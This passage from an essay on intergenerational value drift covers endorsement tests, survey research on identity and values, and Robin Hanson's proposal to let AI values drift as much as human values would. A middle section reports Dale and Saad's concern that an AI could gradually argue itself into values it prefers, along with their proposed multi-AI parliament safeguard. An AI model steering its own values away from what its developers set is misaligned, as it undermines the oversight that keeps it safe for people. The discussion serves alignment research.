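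Aristotle is also an odd choice of judge. Many people in Athens in his time were slaves, and they belonged to the earlier generation as much as he did. Most of them would have needed little reflection to welcome a world without slavery. If "the earlier party" means a whole generation, a change may have had supporters from the beginning among people whose opinions nobody recorded. Asking only philosophers and property owners would make such a change look more like a break with the past than it was.

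### Where reflection might lead

The test assumes that there is one answer to what someone would think after reflecting, but there may not be. Suppose we could educate Aristotle twice from the same starting point. The first time, he spends a month with a freed slave and then reads a defence of slavery. The second time, he reads the defence first. If he condemns slavery after one education and defends it after the other, there is no single answer to what he would think after reflecting.

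We could approve a change only if Aristotle would endorse it however his reflection went, or we could approve it if he would endorse it after at least one way of reflecting. The strict rule would block many good changes, because a change would fail if even one way of reflecting left him stubbornly opposed. The lax rule would allow any change that a sufficiently skilful persuader could get him to accept.

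It is also unclear how much reflection is enough. Newman's example is St Peter, a Jew who had kept the dietary laws all his life and then received a command to eat unclean animals. Newman thinks the command was already implicit in Peter's faith, yet he says it must have come as an extreme shock, which neither a short time nor the force of reason could have overcome. If so, someone can think carefully for a week and still reject what their own beliefs imply. Giving people longer to reflect might help, but it also gives them more time to change in ways that have nothing to do with reasons.

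Arguments can lead to drastic changes in values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that our values are unjustified because they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track moral truth. They compare this to learning that your belief that baobab trees are native to Australia came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it.

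Some philosophers use such arguments against particular values, like selfishness, the desire for retribution, or the priority we give to our own species. Others use them against all of morality. If Aristotle accepted an argument against all of morality, he would give up his defence of slavery, but also his belief that friendship matters. It would be strange to say that a successor who cared about nothing had carried on Aristotle's values just because Aristotle could have been argued into caring about nothing too.

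Dale and Saad are mainly concerned with AI systems, which might encounter such arguments after training and revise their values in response. They think it is better for an AI to change too little than too much, because responding badly to one kind of argument could make a safe system dangerous, while responding well wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous system safe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who must avoid any goal that would destroy that future but can recover from lesser mistakes.

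They also point out that a system might respond acceptably to any single argument and still go wrong after a sequence of them. This is the same problem as the forced march, with arguments in place of generations. If a system has some freedom in how it responds to each argument, it could move a little further each time towards values it would like to have. It might even seek out arguments for those values, as people do when they read only one newspaper. Endorsement at every step therefore doesn't guarantee that the original system or generation would endorse the result, and anyone using the test has to decide whether the founders must approve or only the most recent generation.

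As a safeguard, they suggest a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree. One member might be a utilitarian, another might believe in strict duties, and a third might defend common sense. An argument that misleads one of them is less likely to mislead them all. To test the parliament, they propose giving it invented evidence that evolution alone explains our belief that premature death is bad, and then asking it to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget, with a single vote against being enough to block the killing.

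The same idea could help with human reflection. A change looks safer if people who start from different moral views all come to accept it. But Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach depends on temporary inaction being less risky than action, which was not true of slavery. A legislature that required a unanimous vote to abolish slavery would have left people enslaved for as long as one member held out.

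### Whether reasons drove past changes

Robin Hanson raises a more basic objection to judging change by how it came about. According to Carlsmith, Hanson holds that human values have changed enormously, mostly because of competition, accident, and economic and technological change, and that rational reflection had little to do with it. Hanson takes this as a reason to accept similar change in AI values. If he is right about the causes, accepting only changes made for good reasons would mean rejecting most of the moral changes in history, including many we are proudest of.

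Surveys give Hanson some support, because much of the change in values comes from cohort replacement and little from adults changing their minds. But reasons could still have played a part. A few people may change their minds because of an argument and then raise or teach a generation that takes the conclusion for granted. Most people who now believe that slavery is wrong never had to be persuaded, but they grew up believing it partly because of the abolitionists' arguments.

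What caused a change is also a separate question from whether the earlier party would endorse it. Suppose slavery ended on some island only because the price of sugar collapsed, and the planters' grandchildren came to think it wicked simply because they had no use for it. Moral argument didn't cause the change, but the planters might still have endorsed it if they had thought honestly about what they were doing. Endorsement seems the better guide here to whether the change counts as loss. The cause is still useful evidence, because a change that began with people weighing arguments, unlike this one, has already passed a partial version of the endorsement test.

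According to Carlsmith, Hanson goes further. He thinks the Greeks would be horrified by modern values even after reflection, and that we should leave future values alone, as they did. Carlsmith replies that this amounts to recommending a future that would horrify us even if we understood it perfectly, and asks why that would be good. He also suspects Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. But he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling later generations, and doesn't think caring about the future requires locking in today's values in detail. People can try to prevent a worthless future and still leave room for changes they would accept on reflection.

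### Weighing past, present and future values

All of these tests sort changes into those that carry values on and those that don't. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) suggests a way to avoid the sorting. Pettigrew discusses people who have to make a decision now although their values have changed and will change again, sometimes because of the decision itself. Someone deciding whether to have a child, for example, may expect parenthood to alter what they care about. He proposes that they evaluate each option by a weighted average of how much their past, present and future selves would value it:

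value of an option = *a* × past value + *b* × present value + *c* × future value

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Pettigrew is writing about a single life, but we can apply the formula to generations. Suppose a town must decide whether to let shops open on Sundays, and we know how each generation would rate the two options from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| | Grandparents | Today's adults | Grandchildren | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 |
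|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Sundays quiet | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Open the shops | 0 | 5 | 8 | 4.3 | 6.0 |

A generation whose values have drifted a little further can have a little less weight. This avoids the sorites paradox, because nobody has to decide whether the grandchildren are still true heirs of the grandparents. But the result depends on the weights, since the shops stay closed if the weights are equal and open if the future has more weight.

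Equal weights may seem unfair to the present generation, because if fifty future generations each count as much as the present one, today's adults have only about 2% of the total weight. Weights could instead depend on Parfit's connectedness, so that generations that share more of our values have more weight. In the lineage that dropped one of its ten original values in each generation, the founders would have a weight of 1, their children 0.9, their grandchildren 0.8 and so on down to zero, which would give the founders about 18% of the total. Pettigrew also considers what people owe to earlier selves who made sacrifices for them. By analogy, grandparents who gave up their land for a public park might have a special claim over what happens to it.

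These are all reasons to give a generation more or less weight, but they conflict, and the formula gives us no way to combine them. We would also need a common scale, since one generation's 8 may reflect a much stronger feeling than another's.

A further problem is that future values depend on what we choose. If we raise children to love whatever we decide, their approval will count in favour of the decision. The average would also include the successors who want only suffering, and they would give the highest rating to the choice that created them. To limit their influence, we would have to judge which values are bad and give those little or no weight. The present generation also sets the weights, so slaveholders could give their own values a weight of 0.9 and their descendants' values 0.1, and the calculation would very likely favour keeping slavery.

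## Finding out how much change people tolerate

It might be fairer to ask everyone how much change is acceptable than to let one group decide. If most people would accept a 10-point change in some value but not a 20-point one, the limit could go somewhere in between. Pollsters have asked parents what they hope to pass on, and psychologists have asked which changes turn someone into a different person. We learn more from their results about which changes people mind than about how much change they would accept.

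### What parents want to pass on

In autumn 2022, Pew asked 3,757 American parents of children under 18 what kind of adults they wanted their children to become. *Parenting in America Today* (Minkin and Horowitz, 2023) reported the answers.

| Hope for the child as an adult | Extremely important | Extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and ethical | 66% | 94% |
| Hardworking | 48% | 88% |
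| Helps others in need | 40% | 81% |
| Accepts people who are different | 42% | 80% |
| Ambitious | 27% | 65% |
| Shares the parent's religious beliefs | 17% | 35% |
| Shares the parent's political beliefs | 4% | 16% |

About twice as many parents put great weight on passing on their religion as on passing on their politics, but far more cared about honesty and hard work than about either. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about politics.

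The figure for religion varies widely between groups. Pew Research Center reports that 70% of White evangelical parents say it's very important that their kids share their religious beliefs, compared with 53% of Black Protestants, 35% of Catholics, 29% of White Protestants who are not evangelical, and 8% of parents with no religion. The figure is 76% among parents who attend services at least weekly and 21% among the rest. A limit on religious drift that suited the average parent would therefore be too loose for most White evangelicals and pointless for most parents with no religion.

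Parents without a religion care about other values. They were slightly more likely than Protestants to want their children to accept people who are different (85% compared with 76%). Some may see letting a child decide about God as one of the values they are handing down.

The gap between 94% for honesty and 35% for religion is partly a result of the wording. Each parent can decide what "honest and ethical" means, so an evangelical and an atheist can both want ethical children but disagree about abortion. The religion question was about the parent's own position. If Pew had asked about children sharing their parents' views of right and wrong, the figure would probably have been well below 94%. This is the problem of levels of description again, and it may make parents look more united about honesty than they are.

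The survey also asked how much similarity matters, not how much difference a parent could tolerate. A Democratic mother who doesn't mind whether her son shares her politics may be imagining a moderate Republican, and she might feel very differently if he became a fascist.

Many parents introduce some change on purpose. Pew Research Center found that 43% of parents were trying to raise their children much as their own parents had raised them, and 44% were trying to do it differently. Asked for specifics, 63% of the first group mentioned values or religion, but only 13% of the second did, so most of the deliberate change seems to be about other things. Pew also found that evangelical and unaffiliated parents were about equally successful at passing on their faith or lack of one, at least until their children are about 17, so wanting to pass on a faith may not make much difference.

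### Which changes make someone a different person

Parents' hopes show what they would like to preserve, but not how much change it takes before the original seems to be gone. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) studied this question for individual people through five online experiments with Americans.

In the first study, 148 participants read about Jim, an accountant who needs part of his brain replaced after a car crash. In one version Jim thinks and acts as before. In the others he loses his ability to recognise objects, his memories, all his desires or his conscience. Participants rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim on a scale from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral. The averages were 2.3 for the unchanged Jim, 2.7 for the one who couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 for loss of memory, 3.7 for loss of desire and 4.8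 for loss of conscience, the only average on the disagreeing side of neutral.

Two of the other experiments used a scale from 0% (no change to the person) to 100% (a complete change). In one, 209 people judged the effect of pills that each removed a single trait. In the other, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and judged how far each of 56 changes would alter the friend's "true self".

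| Kind of trait | Pill removes it | Friend changes over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Basic cognition | – | 38% |
| Memory | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

For the old friend, each of the 14 moral changes scored higher than all 42 others. The 17-point gap between morality and personality is large, about one standard deviation of the differences between each participant's ratings of the two. Moral traits also ranked first in the remaining experiments, on souls that move into new bodies (318 people) and on reincarnation (118 people). Participants thought honesty would survive reincarnation in 89% of the trials where it appeared, and messiness in 6%.

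These judgements don't fit a simple count of psychological connections. A man who has lost every memory has presumably lost more connections than one who has lost only his conscience, yet participants thought he was closer to being the same man. A measure of drift meant to match people's sense of continuity should therefore give moral values more weight than tastes, perhaps about twice as much, based on the old friend case (62% against 31%).

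These percentages can't set a limit, though. They can't be added together, since two moral changes at 62% each would exceed a complete change of person, and no particular score marks the point where the friend becomes a different person. It is also unclear how much religion matters. Piety scored lowest of the 12 moral traits a pill could remove, which fits Pew's finding that parents care less about faith than about honesty. But becoming spiritual was among the most important changes in the old friend.

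Other researchers dispute that morality is what matters. In three studies, Taylor, Kalbach and Rose found that people's judgements of identity depended directly on whether someone had kept their purpose, and not on their moral character. If they are right, people might think a hospital that stopped treating the sick had lost its identity even if all its staff remained kind and honest. Judgements also vary with the person making them. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give morality less priority, or none, when they decide whether someone is still the same.

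### Changes for the worse

Strohminger and Nichols included both good and bad moral changes in the old friend. The seven bad ones, such as becoming racist or cruel, average 65%, and the seven good ones, such as becoming honest or generous, average 60%. Becoming a better person therefore seems to change someone almost as much as becoming a worse one.

Tobia tested the effect of the direction of a change more carefully in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (2015). Gage was a railway worker who survived an iron rod going through his brain in 1848 and became so unpleasant that friends called him "no longer Gage". Philosophers often cite the case to show that a big enough change makes someone a different person. Tobia gave 140 people one of two versions of the story. In one, a kind man becomes cruel after the accident, and in the other a cruel man becomes kind, so the size of the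 change is about the same. Two characters disagree about whether he is still the same person, and participants rated which one they agreed with on a scale from 1 (he is the same person) to 7 (the original man no longer exists).

The average rating was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. The standardised difference, *d*, is 0.36, which researchers usually call small to medium. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who read that he became cruel would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, assuming ratings follow a bell curve.

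Tobia then gave another 140 people either Parfit's story of the young Russian socialist or a reversed version, in which the young man wants to keep his land and later becomes generous. The averages were 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed version (*d* = 0.40). All four averages in the two experiments are below the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned on average towards saying that the man was the same person even after a change for the worse, though less strongly than after a change for the better.

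Tobia's literary example, *Flowers for Algernon*, raises a further problem with measuring distance. Charlie, who has a mental disability, becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines. Readers tend to see the brilliant Charlie as the same man as before, and the decline as a kind of death, although it brings him back close to where he started. Similarly, if a society abolished slavery and restored it a century later, a measure of total distance from its founders would show no drift, but many people would feel that something had been lost.

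Tobia's results can be read in two ways. If the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, people's intuitions about these cases are poor evidence, because something irrelevant influences them. If direction does matter to identity, nobody can judge continuity without first judging whether the change was good. The slaveholders are again a problem for this second reading, since those who thought abolition a disaster would also have seen it as a break with the past. So when someone says that a successor has lost the old values, they may partly mean that they dislike the new ones. A survey would have to ask separately whether the old values were lost and whether respondents dislike the new ones.

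We can't even be sure what participants mean by "the same person". *One—But Not the Same* discusses whether the phrase expresses strict identity or only similarity, and Tobia considers whether "no longer Gage" is an exaggeration, like "I am not myself today". This uncertainty matters less for generations, because there we are trying to judge similarity of the right kind.

### Whether a group feels continuous

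A nation or a church may be a better model for a line of generations than Jim or Gage. *Perceived collective continuity* (Sani, Bowe and colleagues, 2007) presents a 12-item questionnaire on how far people see their own group as lasting through time. Half the items are about cultural continuity, meaning that the group hands down its values, beliefs and traditions. The other half are about historical continuity, meaning that the events and periods of the group's past are causally connected and form a coherent story.

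The second half is useful because it allows for change. People can think that their country's values have changed a great deal and still see its history as one continuous story. Individuals seem to see their own lives in a similar way. *Being oneself through time* (2017) reports that 7,287 adults from 55 cultural groups drew their sense of being the same over time from a life story and links to the past, as well as from stability.

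Sani (2008), in *Perceiving collective continuity*, used the questionnaire in a series of small studies. Among 200 students in Dundee and 180 members of the public in Dundee and Edinburgh, people who saw more continuity also identified more strongly with the group. A person one standard deviation higher on continuity was about 0.4 standard deviations higher on identification (standardised coefficients of 0.43 and 0.42). Seeing continuity didn't always go with wanting things to stay as they were. Among 80 Scottish students, those who saw more continuity were more supportive of independence from the United Kingdom (0.31), while among 90 Valencian students, those who saw more continuity were less supportive of independence from Spain (−0.24).

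Two further experiments cast doubt on using perceived continuity to set limits. In the first, Sani asked 88 students in Valencia to write about their feelings about either their own death or their next important exam. Those who wrote about death then rated Spain as more continuous than the others did. The second experiment, with 80 students, gave the same result. If half an hour of writing about death can raise the rating without any change in Spanish values, a government could find its citizens more satisfied with the nation's continuity after a war or an epidemic, regardless of how much their values had changed.

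The questionnaire measures how continuous people think their group is, but not what would make them stop seeing it as continuous. A dispute in the Church of England over the ordination of women provides some evidence on that. *Should we stay or should we go* (2002) reports on 211 church officials who opposed ordaining women. The data fitted a model in which opponents first see the new rule as a fundamental change to something central, then come to believe that it has subverted the church's identity, and then think about leaving. In the model, that belief leads to thoughts of leaving partly because opponents feel they can't voice their dissent, and partly because they feel the church is no longer united. Other models might fit the same data, and nobody in the sample supported the change. Still, two officials could agree on exactly what had changed but disagree about whether it was central,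 and measuring the size of the change wouldn't reveal that disagreement.

### The end-of-history illusion

People's answers about future change may also be skewed because they underestimate how much they themselves will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) found that people of all ages think they have changed a lot in the past but will change little from now on.

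To study values, the researchers recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through a television show's website and asked how important each of the ten values on Schwartz's list was to them. Some participants then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the change predicted by people of one age with the change remembered by people ten years older. For example, 30-year-olds' predictions and 40-year-olds' memories both described the decade from 30 to 40. People predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap was widest for the young but still present among people over 50, and the regression coefficient was larger in magnitude for values (−0.46) than for personality (−0.14) or for preferences such as food and music (−0.19).

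The illusion can cost people money. In another of their studies, with 170 people, some participants said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others, asked about the band they had loved ten years before, would pay only $80 to see it that week.

*"The end of history illusion" illusion* (Jarrett, 2013) raises the objection that the evidence relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they used to differ. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out for personality with a survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about a decade apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the score was 0.52 for actual change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. Memory therefore looked accurate, while people seemed to predict too little change. But inconsistent answers can make actual change look bigger than it is, as in the Dutch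 panel, so remembered change may match an overestimate. The values study did not compare remembered change with actual change.

Researchers later argued about life satisfaction, for which the same American survey had three rounds of data. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people either predicted their future satisfaction correctly or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the data and found that people expected too little change. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that the two teams were measuring different things. On a scale from 0 to 10, satisfaction moved up or down by an average of 0.97 points, and people had predicted 0.82. But only 36% of people had expected too little change, while 38% were right and 26% had expected too much.

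Both teams can be right, because a minority with large errors can shift the average. The illusion is probably real, but on this evidence it is small for life satisfaction, and its size for values is uncertain. It may also vary between countries. According to The Psychologist, Haas and Omura compared around 5,000 Japanese and American adults and found that Americans were more prone to the illusion.

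People who believe their values have reached their final form may too readily accept a strict limit on change, because they don't expect their own to change again. One remedy is to first ask them how their values have changed in the past. A 60-year-old who is glad to have dropped the views they held at 25 might hesitate to stop the next generation from doing the same.

### The illusion of moral decline

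People also tend to think everyone else is becoming less moral. In 2023 the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert published an analysis in *Nature* of surveys and experiments with more than 12 million participants. People in at least 60 countries believed morality was declining, and had believed so for at least 70 years. On 84% of 177 questions put to Americans between 1949 and 2019, most respondents said morality had declined. They attributed the decline both to individuals becoming less moral as they age and to younger generations being less moral than older ones.

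When surveys asked people about the morality of their contemporaries, however, the answers stayed about the same over the decades. If people had been growing less kind and honest for 70 years, these ratings should have fallen. Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the illusion of decline by suggesting that the present seems bad because we hear more about bad behaviour than good, and the past seems better because the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones. As this explanation predicts, people saw less decline, or none, when asked about people they knew well or about the time before they were born.

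One weakness is that the respondents' standards may have changed too. If standards fell along with behaviour, people would keep giving their neighbours the same ratings. Some questions were about concrete experiences, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because ideas of respect also change. Average ratings of morality as a whole could also stay stable while particular values, such as attitudes to homosexuality, changed a lot.

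Tobia's results suggest that the illusion could lead people to report a loss that hasn't happened. People who wrongly think the young are worse will be more likely to say that the young have broken with their elders. A survey on drift should therefore describe a specific change, with figures, rather than ask for general impressions of "young people today".

### Questions for a survey about AI successors

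Participants in all of these studies judged people or human groups. A survey about AI models would need questions about amounts of change. Different respondents could get different versions of the same case, such as "In tests, the assistant you use now tells people an unwelcome truth in 90 out of 100 conversations. Its replacement does so in 80. Should the company release it?" Other respondents would see 88, 70 or 50 in place of 80. Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented).

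| Fall in honest answers | Respondents who would accept the new model |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 90% |
| 10 points | 70% |
| 20 points | 45% |
| 40 points | 15% |

If we draw a straight line between neighbouring results, half of the public would accept a fall of up to 18 points, and two-thirds would accept a fall of up to 11. So even with a perfect survey, we would still have to choose how large a majority to require. This has an advantage over choosing the number of points directly, because people have long experience of setting majorities in constitutions and club rules.

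The survey would need some further variations to deal with the problems described above:

- **Continuity and approval.** Ask whether the new model carries on the old one's values, and separately whether it is better.
- **Direction.** Show some respondents a rise in honesty of the same size.
- **Steps.** Describe one fall of 20 points to some people and ten falls of 2 points to others. If people accept the second and reject the first, their answers can't support a consistent limit.
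- **Cause.** Say that the change came from users' feedback, from a deliberate decision by the company, or from an accident in training.
- **A human comparison.** Put the same figures to other respondents as a change between one generation of doctors and the next.

The last variation would show whether people want a stricter standard for machines than for their own descendants. They might well have good reasons, since a patient can go to another doctor, while one model may answer millions of people at once.

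### Tolerance as a value that drifts

A more serious objection, which would hold even if people answered all of this thoughtfully, is that tolerance of change is itself a value and can drift along with the others. A limit that follows public tolerance would then move with the values it is supposed to restrain.

Pew's figures show how easily this could happen. About 29% of American adults have no religion. If the same is true of parents, and 8% of unaffiliated parents think it very important to pass on their beliefs about religion, then about 46% of religious parents must think so to give the national average of 35%. Suppose the unaffiliated share rises to 45%, as it would in a few generations at present rates of switching. The national average would fall to 29% without either group changing its views, so people would on average become more relaxed about the decline of religion as it happened.

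The drift can also go the other way, toward a stricter limit. A generation that came to prize obedience might tighten the limit until no later generation could question it, which would be a form of lock-in. Successors can also influence the people who judge them. Children change their parents' minds, and a chatbot that talks to millions of people could make them more comfortable with chatbots like itself, even if no one intended it.

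Fixing the limit at what some founding generation would tolerate would bind everyone after it to that generation's view of change. For example, a poll of free colonists in 1750 would have found little tolerance for abolition.

The best reply is that the purpose of asking people is to give them a say. A limit on how far values may change affects everyone who has to live under it, so they have a claim to be heard even if their answers are biased and will be different in thirty years. We hold elections even though voters change their minds. Being heard may also make people readier to live with a change they dislike. In the Church of England study, feeling unable to voice dissent was part of what connected a sense of betrayal to the wish to leave.

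Both the objection and the reply seem right. Public tolerance can't be what makes a limit correct, because a more tolerant public would make the same change acceptable without altering anything else about it. But a well-reasoned limit can still lack authority if nobody asked the people it governs, including those who bear the harm, as the enslaved did in 1750.

Researchers can at least track how tolerance drifts by putting the same cases to each new generation, as the Duke team did with its repeated research idea. They can then see whether people are accepting more because successors have changed less or because the public has become more tolerant. Anyone who loosens a limit because the public has become more tolerant should have to say so.

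## Allowing AI values to change as much as human values would have

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Robin Hanson proposes letting digital minds change their values in roughly the styles and degrees that humans would have if digital minds had never existed. Digital minds include AI systems and emulations, which are computer copies of human brains. Hanson would allow this even if digital minds change much faster than we do, and so reach any given distance from our values sooner. This human-parity rule treats human value change as the limit itself, rather than just a way to spot unusual changes, and the limit doesn't depend on what the public will tolerate.

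### Why Hanson expects human values to drift

The rule comes from a theory of how cultures change. People can try some parts of a culture one at a time. Anyone can play a new kind of song, and others can copy it if they like it. Norms and status markers are harder to vary, because people who deal with each other need to share them. A gentleman who decided on his own that insults no longer called for a duel would have looked like a coward. Hanson concludes that norms improve mainly through competition between whole cultures, as the more successful ones grow and others copy them.

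That competition depends on having a variety of cultures and on bad norms having consequences. Hanson thinks both have weakened over the past few centuries. Travel and trade have made cultures more alike, and poverty, disease and war now destroy fewer of them. Norms also change faster within each culture, partly because people admire activists who overturn them. As a result, norms drift, with little selection for those that help a society last.

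Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he predicts that world population will start to fall within a few decades, and that innovation will then pause for a long time. Within a few centuries, small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews, would replace today's dominant culture. Hanson calls the theory plausible but not obvious. Even if it is right, a culture that is "maladaptive" in this sense is unlikely to last but isn't necessarily bad. People might, on reflection, endorse a norm that lowers the birth rate.

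Digital minds might end cultural drift. They would be quick to copy, so if the law allowed it, competition would push their wages down to subsistence, and cultures with bad norms would once again fail. Hanson worries in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* that people could prevent this by loving AIs enough to shield them from the market, or by fearing them enough to force them to follow human culture. One commenter asks why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out. The theory explains why cultures that have survived competition tend to last, but gives no reason to expect that they would have a place for us.

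This hope also fits badly with the human-parity rule. The rule allows human-style changes, but minds competing at subsistence level would face much harsher selection than most people do now. The rule refers to how humans would have changed from now on, so it would not be enough for Hanson to reply that our ancestors lived under similar pressure until a few centuries ago.

### The charge of partiality

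Hanson thinks the demand for stricter limits on AI is a prejudice. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that AIs are literally our descendants. He uses "genes" for whatever shapes the behaviour of a creature and its descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that developers are now giving AIs our habits of friendship, laughter, law and inquiry because AIs have to work among us, and that they will pass these habits on to the AIs they help build.

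Hanson compares fear of AI to a campaign to stop anyone from leaving Earth, on the grounds that space people would one day outnumber Earth people. Taking sides might make sense once two rival populations exist. But nobody lives in space yet, and the people who moved there would be our own descendants, so keeping them at home would protect nobody's lineage. He thinks keeping minds human is the same mistake.

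Lantz paraphrases a more general version of the argument. Favouring your family or region helps spread your genes and ideas, because the people you favour share more of them than outsiders do, but favouring your own generation over later ones does not. Hanson counts favouring biological minds over artificial ones as a case of favouring your own generation, and complains that people demand a conformity from AIs that they would never demand from their grandchildren.

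Hanson had already made this point in a reply to the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which someone later reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. They had warned that machines far more capable than us might destroy what we value. Hanson replaced "machines" with "descendants" in their warning and argued that it applied just as well. When change speeds up, people live alongside younger generations who are more powerful than they are and more different from them, whatever those generations are made of. He called people who would hold back progress until they could guarantee their successors' values "value totalitarians".

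But calling AIs our "descendants" doesn't show that we should treat them like children. As the person who reposted the reply points out, we could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant, and nobody thinks we should treat those that way. Someone has to show that AIs resemble children in the ways that matter.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects, in Lantz's paraphrase, that we can't learn from evolution which loyalties we ought to have. Aaronson also distinguishes wanting your group to dominate from wanting it to continue to exist, and thinks many more people would defend the second. This distinction is a good reply to the charge of prejudice, because a person can oppose a future in which AIs replace humanity without believing that humans should rule over AIs.

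### The rule under three clocks

If we accept parity anyway, how much change it allows depends on the unit of time we use, such as calendar years, generations, or doublings of the economy.

Suppose that without AI, support for free speech, measured from 0 to 100, would move 5 points in each human generation of 25 years, and the human economy would double every 15 years, roughly Hanson's figure for today. Suppose also that developers replace their models every six months and that an economy run by digital minds doubles every three months. Hanson expects such an economy to double every few months, or faster. The rates are invented, apart from the 15 years.

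Over five calendar years, humans would go through a fifth of a generation. Developers would go through ten generations of models. The digital economy would double 20 times, which would take humans 300 years, or 12 generations. If *n* is the number of human generations' worth of change that a clock allows, then

change in a constant direction = 5 × n

typical change in random directions = 5 × √n

The second formula is smaller when there are many generations, because random steps partly cancel out.

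| Clock | Human generations' worth of change in five years | Points allowed, constant direction | Points allowed, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Generations | 10 | 50 | 16 |
| Economic doublings | 12 | 60 | 17 |

If values drift in a constant direction, the doubling clock allows 60 times as much change as the calendar. Over ten years, both of the faster clocks would allow support for free speech to move from one end of the scale to the other. The clocks would give different limits even if AI never sped up the economy. If the economy doubled every 15 years, the doubling clock would allow 1 point of change in five years, the same as the calendar, while the generation clock would still allow 50.

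Hanson's wording rules out measuring the allowed change in calendar years, since he would accept AI values changing as much as human values would have, but in less time. Counting generations of models would work poorly, because a company could double its allowance by releasing models twice as often. Economic doublings fit his theory best. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he says that cultures have changed at rates roughly tracking technological and economic change, and that those rates may rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He also considers a future in which a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's rates.

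Hanson's own forecast limits how long the doubling clock can be used. He thinks humans without digital minds have only about 70 years' worth of innovation left before the long pause. At 15 years per doubling, that is fewer than five doublings, which a digital economy would complete in about 14 months. After that, there would be no human growth to compare it with. We could instead base the allowance on where human values would end up. Hanson expects groups like the Amish to inherit the world, so the allowance would be something like the distance between today's dominant culture and theirs, which is enormous.

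Someone also has to decide which humans' values to use as the baseline. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson discusses World Values Survey results showing that countries' values have moved apart, and names Sweden, Norway, Switzerland and the Netherlands as the most extreme leaders of the Western trend towards individual freedom. A Swedish baseline would allow AI's views on divorce or children's obedience to change a lot, while one from Asia or Africa, where average answers to such questions hardly moved, would allow almost no change. Hanson thinks ordinary people tend to follow elites eventually, and that the world's elites are probably closer to the West. That might favour the Swedish figures, but it is a prediction about how human values will change, which is what the baseline is supposed to measure.

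### How alien is too alien

Carlsmith notes that Hanson tends not to say how alien a successor can be before it is too alien. Lantz's paraphrase contains a partial answer. When Zvi Mowshowitz pressed him, Hanson said he would regret AI if its results were worse than humanity living a while longer and then going extinct. He found such judgements hard to make, but said a vast uniform expanse would disappoint him and something with many complex, interacting parts would look interesting.

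Complexity seems too weak a standard. A common example of a worthless future is one in which an AI turns the universe into paperclips, and Carlsmith asks whether a diverse ecosystem of office supplies would be much better. Hanson also expects future minds to keep many legacies of our time, just as computer languages and the locations of cities persist today, but Carlsmith wonders whether these would be legacies we care about.

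Carlsmith concludes that if human values would drift into something horrifying even without AI, as Hanson seems to think, anyone who cares about the future should take more care over human values as well. If the partiality charge succeeds, we should hold AIs and our human descendants to the same standard, but that doesn't mean we should relax the standard for AIs instead of tightening the one for humans.

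Hanson prefers the relaxed standard because he fears the concentration of power that preventing unwanted drift everywhere would require. Some authority would need to stop every team in the world from building minds with unapproved values. He also fears that a civilisation afraid of change would never settle other stars.

One commenter in *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* suggests a delay instead. People could try to learn which directions of drift are desirable before allowing much of it, and even more than ten years of this would be a small part of a possible billion years. The commenter admits that the research might never succeed and that the delay could permanently stifle the future. Hanson doubts that thinking would achieve much without practice. He says that if engineers in 1960 had stopped to think about computers for 20 years before building any, they probably wouldn't have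 come up with much. That argument is persuasive for machines whose failures people can fix, but less so for a change in values that could be permanent.

### Shared biology and dependence on people

Many critics think human drift has natural limits that AI drift lacks. A reader of *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* imagines showing the modern world to a Stone Age hunter-gatherer. Most of it would make no sense to them, but they would recognise families, love and beauty, and might think it a future worth caring about. They would not feel that way about a world of spotless, empty houses that the descendants of an AI built only for cleaning might make. Another critic, commenting on Hanson's 2012 reply, says descendants have not typically had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors.

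Hanson answers that anthropology shows humans are highly plastic, with no obvious limit on how strange their values could become. He adds that AIs start close to us because companies make them act as if they shared our values, much as schools do with children. He thinks critics unfairly compare far-future AIs with today's humans, since far-future humans would be strange too. He also asks people who feel safer with human descendants how sure they are that those descendants wouldn't kill the generations before them if culture were changing that fast.

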